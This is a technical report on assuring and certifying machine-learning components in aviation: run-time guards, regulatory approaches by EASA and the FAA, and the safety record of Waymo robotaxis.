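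The standards body ASTM published this approach as F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, calls the approach run-time assurance. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though it may also apply to parts of crewed ones. The guarded function can be performed by a neural network, a car part with no aviation documentation, or a person.

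Members of the working group explain its main rules in Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*. The guard needs the design assurance level that the guarded function would otherwise have needed, so if a network's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup all need Level A. The guard must also cover every condition in which the network operates. If M is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R is the set in which some backup can keep the aircraft safe, the network may operate only in

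M ∩ R,

the conditions that belong to both sets. Where there is a gap, developers have to build another monitor or backup, or forbid the network to operate there.

### One unsafe proposal per thousand hours

The hazard rate of a guarded system is

r × q,

where r is how often the network makes an unsafe proposal and q is the probability that the guard fails when it does. The guard can fail because the monitor misses the proposal or reacts too late (probability m), or because the backup takes over and can't recover (probability b). Together these give q = m + (1 − m)b, which is close to m + b when both are small.

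If the network makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours, r is 10⁻³. The limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹, so q must be at most 10⁻⁶, which means the guard may fail on only one unsafe proposal in a million. If the monitor and the backup split these failures equally, each may fail on about one unsafe proposal in two million. The next table shows how the requirement changes with the network's quality.

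| Unsafe proposals by the network | Largest share on which the guard may fail | Unsafe proposals it must handle without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 1 in 100 | 300 |

A better network is much easier to guard, and ASTM advises developers not to use a guard as a substitute for designing the guarded function well.

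Testers save time by generating unsafe proposals on purpose. If they flew the aircraft and waited for unsafe proposals, every row would take the same 3 billion hours as testing an unguarded network. In a simulator, engineers can replace the network with a program that keeps steering at hills. Three million ten-second encounters would take one computer about a year, or a hundred computers less than four days.

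Those encounters have to resemble the network's real mistakes, because q is the guard's failure probability in exactly those cases. Suppose the guard passes all three million simulated dives, but in service 1% of the network's unsafe proposals occur because ice has blocked an airspeed probe that the monitor also uses. If the false airspeed always makes the monitor fail too, q is at least 1% and the hazard rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10,000 times the limit. The guard's record on ordinary flights would not reveal this. Networks tend to fail in unusual conditions, and sensors often become unreliable in the same conditions, so engineers should expect some overlap until they have evidence against it.

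### A guard that might be perfect

Unlike a second network, a simple guard could plausibly contain no faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how much this helps, and a textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, sketches their method.

Engineers can't safely multiply the failure rates of two channels, because both may fail on the same inputs. But a program is either free of faults or not, whatever input it happens to receive. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply the probability that the complex channel fails, P_A, by the probability that the simple channel has any fault, P_B. They make the pessimistic assumption that a faulty guard always fails when the complex channel does. They then add C, the probability of a common cause that defeats both channels, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements:

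C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

The chapter's example sets P_A and P_B at 10⁻³ each. For C it uses 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest figure the British nuclear industry allows in claims about common-cause faults. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly help. As an hourly rate, that is 11,000 times aviation's catastrophic limit. Even without common-cause faults, bringing a network that makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours down to 10⁻⁹ per hour would require an assessor to be 99.9999% sure that the guard was perfect.

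Nobody has shown that a guarded network meets the limit. But regulators don't require that of conventional flight software either, because they accept Level A evidence instead. If they treated a Level A guard the same way, a guarded network would have roughly the same support as the software already flying. This is a good argument as long as the guard covers every condition in which the network operates, which is difficult for many uses.

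### Twelve F-16s

The best flight evidence comes from a guard for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. ASTM uses it as its worked example of run-time assurance, with the pilot as the unverified controller. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

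The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. In one case, a student passed out during a training flight and the system began recovering the aircraft. The student regained consciousness in time to help with the pull-up.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also begin fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

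These saves show that the arrangement works in real emergencies, but they are weak evidence for a failure rate as low as one in a million. The count leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, and even if there were none, 12 successes would only support a miss rate below about 22% of impending crashes. The development tests are stronger evidence. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, which would support a failure rate below about 1 in 560 if the tests resembled real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the share of these deaths that the system can prevent at 98%. A guard that missed the other 2% would fail 20,000 times as often as is acceptable for the network in the example.

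Auto GCAS protects pilots who would be flying anyway, so every crash it prevents is a gain. If a company uses a guard to justify putting an unverified network in control, the guard has to make up for a risk that wouldn't otherwise exist. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, but a network should not be allowed to override its guard.

Learned controllers have also flown with a guard in place. They have flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in practice dogfights. Its computers disconnect the experimental controller if the aircraft exceeds preset limits, and safety pilots on board can disconnect it by hand. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that newer AI-capable F-16s are also flying with a "human on the loop", a person who supervises and can intervene. This is a sensible way to test, but the flights are weak evidence of how an automatic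 guard would perform alone, because a trained pilot is a far more capable backup than any simple program.

### Storing the network's mistakes

A different kind of guard deals with the mistakes before the aircraft takes off. It suits collision avoidance systems such as ACAS Xu, whose networks stand in for a huge table of advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how to build one:

1. Train the network on every entry in the table.
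2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry that the network gets wrong, along with the correct advice.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry and look it up among the stored corrections. If it isn't there, use the network.

Developers normally hold back some data to test a network on examples it hasn't seen. They don't need to here, because step 2 covers every input the network will ever receive. They want the network to memorise the data, which would usually be a fault.

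The paper tests this on two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the table | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

Both would fit in a current flight computer, whereas a version that used only tables would need at least 4,096 MiB. In the system for climbs and descents, the corrections take up over 99% of the space. The paper estimates that a more compact format would shrink that whole system from 223 to about 20 MiB.

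The guarantee holds however bad the network is, though a terrible network would need so many corrections that it no longer saved memory. But the guarantee covers only agreement with the table, so the safety net will reproduce any bad advice the table contains. Its advice can also differ from that of the original systems between table entries, because it rounds while they blend the values of neighbouring entries.

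The test systems are also much smaller than real ones. The turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The paper estimates that covering the full range of conditions would take about 10,000 times as many entries for each part of that system, and says the sizes of its test systems don't predict the size of a real product. A larger obstacle for most other uses, including the runway camera, is that the method requires a correct answer for every possible input.

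### Sensors the monitor can trust

A monitor is only as reliable as the information it receives. To check a network that controls an aircraft's movements, it needs speed, height and attitude, which airliners already measure with several certified sensors. But a monitor for a network that interprets camera images often needs the same information the network is meant to provide.

Suppose the runway detector reports the runway 30 metres to the left of its true position. The aircraft flies smoothly towards grass. Its speed, descent rate and bank angle are normal, so a monitor that checks only these will not detect the error. To detect it, the monitor would need its own accurate source for the runway's position, which would leave little need for the camera.

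Supporters of run-time assurance can answer that a check can be much cruder than the thing it checks. A satellite position good to 10 metres is too coarse to guide a wheel onto the centreline, but it can reveal that a network has lined the aircraft up with a taxiway 150 metres away. The monitor can also reject a runway that seems to jump sideways between images. ASTM's design allows for combining several poor sensors into a better one and checking readings against known laws of motion. These checks should catch many large errors, but a steady error of a few metres just before touchdown could get past all of them.

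Another option is to monitor the images and disconnect the network when they look unlike its training data. That would have helped little in the runway test by Dario and colleagues, where the detector made most of its mistakes on images that seemed normal.

### Altitude, landing and traffic

The guard also needs somewhere safe to take the vehicle. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation assumes that a safe state always exists and that the system detects every dangerous failure of the complex channel. These assumptions are far more realistic in some cases than in others.

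| | Aircraft at altitude | Aircraft landing | Car in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fallback | Fly straight and level | Climb away and try again | Brake or pull over |
| Time to act | Often minutes | Seconds | Often a second or two |
| What the monitor must know | The aircraft's own motion and nearby traffic | Also where the runway is | Where everyone nearby is and what they may do next |

An aircraft at altitude is close to ideal for switching to a fallback, because it has thousands of metres of air below it and a simple autopilot can keep it level while the crew works out what happened. Climbing away is a good fallback for most of a landing approach, but it is no longer available once the aircraft is on the runway with reverse thrust selected.

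A car in traffic lacks a safe fallback. At 30 metres per second, it needs about 64 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. Stopping may prevent one collision and cause another, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. The monitor also has to detect other road users, which is the part of driving that most needs machine learning.

F3269 deals with missing fallbacks by restricting where the network may operate. A shuttle at 5 metres per second can stop in about 2 metres, so braking is a much better fallback for it than for a car on a motorway. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone that flies only over thinly populated land. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the guard ends the flight before the drone can reach people on the ground. Losing the drone counts as safe because nobody is on board, so this fallback can't be used on passenger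 aircraft.

People can also step in where automated systems fall short. In another example, from an FAA software specialist, a simple backup can take over from a learned autopilot, and the pilot can take over from both. This is reasonable for a small aircraft with an attentive pilot, but relying on the pilot's attention gives up one of the main reasons for automating the flight.

### False alarms

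Engineers can make a monitor miss fewer unsafe proposals by having it intervene earlier, but it will then intervene more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose it checks the network ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 100,000. That is 360 false alarms per 1,000 hours, while the network in the earlier example makes one unsafe proposal in that time. The backup would take over about every three hours, almost always unnecessarily. If the network's purpose was to save fuel or land in poor weather, such frequent takeovers would remove much of the benefit.

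Each takeover also carries some risk. Sudden changes in the controls can upset the aircraft, and a monitor near its threshold may switch back and forth between the two controllers. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch, and advises them to prevent rapid switching and set an acceptable false alarm rate.

Auto GCAS shows that a late threshold can work. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would soon stop trusting a system that kept pulling them up. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, so it doesn't interrupt most low flying, but this requires accurate terrain data and a well-understood recovery manoeuvre. Engineers can also ignore alarms that last for only a single check, though this slightly delays the response. At altitude, an extra half second is usually harmless. But a car following another at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in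 that time, and if it brakes for a false alarm, the car behind may hit it.

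## What will aviation regulators accept from machine learning?

A learned component has a realistic chance of approval today if its failure would be classed as "major" at worst, which puts it at design assurance Level C or D. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compared the two regulators' positions in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper for a helicopter conference in September 2025. They report that EASA will at first refuse applications with a learned component at Level A or B, because there is little operational experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it at those levels.

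The boundary happens to fall roughly where testing stops being sufficient, because testers could realistically show that a system meets the limit for a major failure condition but not the limit for a hazardous one.

### Levels of AI and levels of assurance

EASA also grades AI applications by what they leave for people to do. It set out the grades in a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). The last column applies the grades to a runway camera.

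| AI level | EASA's name | What the AI does | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorts images after the flight |
| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Flies the approach while the pilot supervises |
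| 3 | Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot |

These numbers are easy to confuse with design assurance levels, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. The two often rise together, because removing the pilot can make a failure more serious. Missing a No Entry sign was only a minor failure in Pai's analysis, but without pilots the same network might need Level B or A. But a small cargo drone over empty land could be Level 3 AI and still do little harm if it failed.

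EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants applicants to show that the person's role, including the training, alerts and means of taking over, is workable in both normal and abnormal conditions. The same evidence would have been worth asking for with MCAS, which used no machine learning.

### The W-shaped process

EASA substitutes learning assurance for written low-level requirements. Learning assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is adequate confidence that the component meets its requirements and will handle new or slightly altered inputs. The definition closely follows the one for development assurance, with learning in place of programming.

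Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The next table pairs each step with the conventional work it replaces or most resembles, though the pairing is approximate.

| Step | What developers have to show | Conventional counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | The operational design domain, and how complete, accurate and well labelled the data must be | Low-level requirements |
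| Data management | The training, validation and test data meet those requirements | Review of the low-level requirements |
| Training | Records connect each version of the model to its data and settings | Writing source code and tracing it to requirements |
| Verification of the model | Good results on independent data, a generalisation bound, and stability under small changes in the input | Requirements-based tests and structural coverage |
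| Implementation | Converting the model for the aircraft's computer does not make it worse | Compiling the source code |
| Verification on the target hardware | The installed component performs as the trained model did | Tests of the finished program |

DO-178C still applies to the code that carries out the network's arithmetic. The new steps cover where the weights came from and how good they are, which DO-178C can't assess.

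For the runway camera, these steps would quickly have caught the LARD images that were outside the stated limits. They would have caught a shortage of runways with worn paint only if somebody had already written worn paint into the data requirements. The process gives engineers a place to record such conditions, but they have to think of the conditions themselves.

Some researchers are trying to make defining the operational design domain less dependent on inspiration. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for this and applies it to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables. The resulting definition was more detailed than others for the same use. But collision avoidance is an easy case, because each input is a distance, angle or speed that an engineer can put limits on.

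Investigators can use the training records to check whether a model's mistake came from the images, labels or settings used to train it, but the records still don't connect the model's weights to requirements.

Verification requires numbers that developers of conventional software never had to provide. One EASA objective requires quantified generalisation bounds, which are practical for estimating an error rate to within about a percentage point but infeasible for demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹.

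Moving a network to the aircraft deserves its own steps because developers train networks on powerful computers and then adapt them to run on small ones, often with less precise arithmetic. In their joint research report, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera systems for aircraft, treat it as fundamental that performance guarantees still hold after this move. If the developer later changes the aircraft's computer, the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

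EASA also requires explainability for two audiences. Engineers and certifiers need to understand why the model behaves as it does, while a pilot needs to know within a few seconds what an alert means and how far to trust it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that it may be impossible to understand a model fully, in which case EASA expects additional safety measures. A run-time monitor would be an obvious choice.

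### From concept papers to rules

Europe has a lot of guidance but no final rules specific to AI. EASA published its first concept paper, which covered only Level 1, in December 2021. Issue 2, a 283-page document published in March 2024, added Level 2. EASA says in the foreword to Issue 2 that the objectives are usable but are not yet definitive or detailed guidance. It partly tests them on examples such as a visual landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

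A concept paper can still bind an applicant through a special condition, which EASA can write when an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition that refers to the rules for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper. EASA wrote it because companies had already proposed using neural networks in their systems and the ordinary rules did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, has said the agency's certification work includes updating special conditions for large aeroplanes.

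EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems EASA has to adapt to aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The text is deliberately generic, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply it to each branch of aviation.

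The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that six months later, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. For now, an applicant has to work from special conditions and concept papers, and the eventual rules may differ from these.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and two more techniques, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and logic, which reviewers can read. Reinforcement learning is harder to assess. It trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding good results instead of supplying correct answers, and the controller usually generates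 its own training data by acting in a simulator. There are no labels to check, so much of what EASA asks of a dataset would have to apply to the simulator and the reward instead.

Issue 3 is in some tension with EASA's refusal to consider Levels A and B. Removing the human tends to raise the required assurance level, so many of the aircraft that Level 3 guidance is meant for would need evidence that EASA doesn't yet accept.

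### The standard that keeps slipping

American and European regulators both accept DO-178C, a software standard written by an international committee. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, set up a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning that both regulators would also accept. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

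The draft uses much the same W-shaped process as EASA. It treats a model and the processing of its inputs and outputs as one item, called the machine learning constituent. This is sensible for a runway camera, where an error in cropping the image could matter as much as an error in the network. According to the draft, engineers cannot fully check whether the installed model matches the trained one by examining a piece of software alone, so they have to check again once the parts are together.

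According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for Level A or B.

The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and slides from that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The next meeting is on 7 December. A companion report on use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, when a report on reinforcement learning is also due.

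The delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support the rules that the AI Act requires it to produce. Without the standard, EASA can tell applicants what to demonstrate but has no agreed industry method to point them to.

### The FAA starts with one altitude adviser

The FAA, by contrast, is approving methods for particular products and plans to generalise later. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it will keep existing processes wherever they work and start with functions that can do little harm. It favours experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights for gaining experience. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals will be for learned AI. EASA's initial limits also exclude learning AI, because they allow only models trained offline on labelled examples.

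The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it were a person. The FAA is concerned about accountability, because people who talk as though the network made a decision may lose sight of the company that designed it.

The FAA first tested its approach on a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A compact neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is at Level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document it usually uses to settle a new question on a single project.

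This was a well-chosen first case, but an easy one. A conventional algorithm already does the job, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the model's output, which nobody can do for a system that interprets camera images.

In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker named Ford explains how Collins approached the FAA and argues that assurance doesn't need to be reinvented. Ford says engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, since a pilot doesn't care whether a neural network or ordinary code produced the advice. Ford is right that the effect on safety doesn't depend on how the feature is implemented. But engineers can verify only behaviour that they observe or can infer, and what they can infer about untested inputs depends heavily on whether the feature uses a neural network or ordinary code.

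| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | General objectives, then products | Products, then general standards |
| Where an applicant finds the requirements | Special conditions and project documents based on the concept papers | Issue papers |
| Emphasis | Data and training as well as the finished model | The finished model |
| Highest level under consideration | C | C, with an agreed method at D |

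The difference in emphasis has led to a dispute. The FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the model they install. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties of the installed model: how closely its output matches the expected answers, what error to expect in use, how confident one can be in that estimate, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, how the model behaves inside and outside its intended conditions, and whether the data cover those conditions.

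The FAA has the stronger argument for Levels C and D, because direct measurement is feasible there and a tidy process doesn't justify skipping it. At higher levels, the measurements on its list face the same limits of testing as any others.

Manufacturers mostly want the regulators to agree with each other. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that certifying everything twice could make learned components too expensive to be worthwhile. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

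### A network that reads runway signs

In a 2021 analysis, researchers at the Technical University of Munich examined how far an applicant could get with the existing standards alone. According to a summary by Patsnap, a software company, they found that a low-criticality learned system can meet every objective if its developers accept certain assumptions. Their test case is a camera system that finds and reads the signs beside runways and taxiways.

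Level D suits a neural network surprisingly well because it doesn't require most of the things a network lacks. Developers mainly have to test the program against its high-level requirements, and "read the sign correctly in these conditions" is an acceptable one.

At Level C, developers need low-level requirements that someone can trace to the code, and a sign-reading network's weights don't provide any. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with an architecture in which two dissimilar networks read the same sign. Aviation's system standards allow each of two independent items to have a lower assurance level than a single item would need, if a serious failure requires both to fail together.

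The weak point is the assumption that the networks fail independently. Suppose each network only just meets the limit for a minor failure condition, 10⁻³ per hour, and the pair has to meet the limit for a major one, 10⁻⁵. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a million hours, a tenth of the limit. With the correlation of 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between image classifiers, both would fail together about 6 times in 10,000 hours, or 60 times the limit. The pair would meet the limit only if the correlation were below about 0.01.

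The true correlation for two good sign readers could be lower, and the system could withhold its answer when they disagree. But the case for Level C still depends on that correlation, which somebody should measure. This is feasible at Level C, because 300,000 hours of testing the pair together would support the limit directly, without assuming independence.

The same approach does not extend easily to Level B. Two Level C channels would have to reduce the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, which again requires a correlation below 0.01, and this time testing the pair directly would take 30 million hours. Level B also adds decision coverage, which means little for a neural network, and requires someone other than the author to verify many more of the items. An independent reviewer can catch an author's misreading of a written rule, but has no more to go on than the author when checking millions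 of weights.

A conventional second channel would make the case stronger. A program that uses satellite navigation and a map of the airport could check whether the sign makes sense at the aircraft's position. The network would then be one source of advice, and the evidence for Level B would come largely from software that engineers already know how to certify. But EASA does not relax its requirements just because a network is one part of a larger system. The applicant would have to show that the conventional channel catches the network's dangerous mistakes.

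### Has anyone got an approval?

The leading candidate is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics manufacturer Avidyne. It uses cameras to spot other aircraft, including gliders and drones that don't broadcast their position, and warns the pilot. A helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported in June that both were aiming for Level C, that the regulators had completed two of four audits, and that approval was likely by the end of the year.

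That date seems to have slipped, because Soudain has said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. In an article on PilotEye, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. If PilotEye or a competitor has since been certified, which would be a world first, the news has attracted very little attention.

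Another candidate for first certification is a system that warns crews when they may run off the end of the runway. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected it to come before traffic detection.

The approved issue paper for Collins's altitude adviser settles how a product could comply but does not certify one, although the adviser is sometimes described as already certified. At the end of 2026, a route exists up to Level C, and the FAA has agreed a complete method for one function at Level D, but no learned component is publicly known to have completed the route at Level C.

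AI faces fewer regulatory obstacles as a tool on the ground than as software on the aircraft. EASA says that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An AI system that writes conventional flight code, along with a proof that a separate program checks, would seem to meet that condition, at least for the properties proved. AI might therefore contribute to Level A software years before a neural network can be approved at that level.

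### "Too slow"

Avidyne applied for PilotEye's approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Five years is a long approval process for a device that gives advice. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that in October 2024 EASA was preparing for a first Level 1 certificate in 2025, and the expected date has kept moving since.

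Delay reduces safety as well as costing money. Pilots of small aircraft now look for gliders by eye and sometimes miss them. A camera that found half of the gliders they miss would prevent some collisions, and when it missed one, the pilot would usually be no worse off than today. Regulators are in effect holding back such an aid until they are satisfied with its reliability, while accepting unaided pilots whose reliability nobody certifies to a numerical standard.

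One reasonable reply is that pilots may look out less once a machine is doing it for them, and then its misses do matter. EASA lists over-trust among the problems it wants applicants to address. Another is that some company had to go first. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before the company's own project. Some of those five years went into working out what an audit of a neural network should consist of, and the next applicant should not have to repeat that work.

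Still, waiting for approval is hard on small companies. Daedalean has since been bought by Destinus, which has a large defence business. Aerospace Testing International reports that Daedalean's civil work will continue alongside work on seekers for interceptors and cruise missiles. There is no evidence that slow approval caused the sale, but civil regulators can't assume that engineers who understand this technology will stay in civil aviation until it is approved.

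### "Still no failure rate"

One valid criticism of learning assurance is that an applicant can complete every step and still not know how often the component will fail. The same is true of DO-178C, whose levels don't translate into failure rates either.

The case for learning assurance is weaker than this comparison suggests. Regulators can accept conventional software without a failure probability because its service record is so good. Learning assurance uses the vocabulary of DO-178C but has no service record of its own. It also drops steps in the old process, such as reading the code against a requirement, that gave reviewers a chance of finding a fault nobody had tested for.

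At Levels C and D the gap is tolerable because operators can fill it with operating experience. A thousand small aircraft that each fly 100 hours a year would accumulate 300,000 hours in three years, enough to support the limit for a major failure condition if no such failure occurred. Soudain has said that EASA would back up an approved traffic detector with continuous safety assessment in service. That assessment can yield a failure rate only if somebody notices the failures, and when a camera misses a glider half a kilometre away, nobody will know unless the pilot happens to see the glider.

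## How reliable have learned controllers been in service?

Regulators want operating experience before they accept learned components in more critical roles, and aviation has very little of it, while driverless cars have hundreds of millions of miles. They combine neural networks with conventional software, several kinds of sensor and remote staff who can advise the car, so their record can't be credited to any one network. That record is still the largest body of evidence on how machines that depend on learning behave in public.

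### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes far more data than its competitors. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
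|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so Waymo's lower crash rate doesn't depend on it.

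The percentages depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own rates in the two cities were similar (0.67 and 0.86 per million miles). Most of the difference between the percentages comes from the human rate, which was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Earlier studies found much the same. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed paper on Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports 79% fewer over the first 56.7 million miles. Insurance claims avoid the problem of unreported crashes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer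 bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of the advantage.

### Is the comparison fair?

Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* points out that Waymo employees helped write much of this research, which is a good reason to want an outside check. It also objects that Waymo did most of its driving in easier conditions, since it drove few freeway miles before November 2025 and about a quarter of human driving is on highways. This limits where the result applies but doesn't bias it, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways too.

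The outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal government from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, although the two methods handle unreported crashes quite differently.

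The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and finds 4% more crashes than for human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco results probably differ partly because IIHS compared cars working in the dense city with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo adjusts for this.

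The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Having fewer people to injure lowers the injury count but can't explain the lower number of crashes overall. The results also cover only Waymo. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined the 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone ran into it in some other way. In only one crash, a moving Waymo hit a person or vehicle and might plausibly share the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour.

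Most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes were stops. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The car stopped when it reached the limits of its operational design domain, as a cautious designer would want, but stopping there was dangerous. The crash illustrates why run-time monitors are so hard to build for cars, which lack a safe fallback in traffic.

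The crash is also missing from Waymo's comparison, which leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison consistent, but if driverless cars cause this kind of crash more often than people do, the published reduction is somewhat too large.

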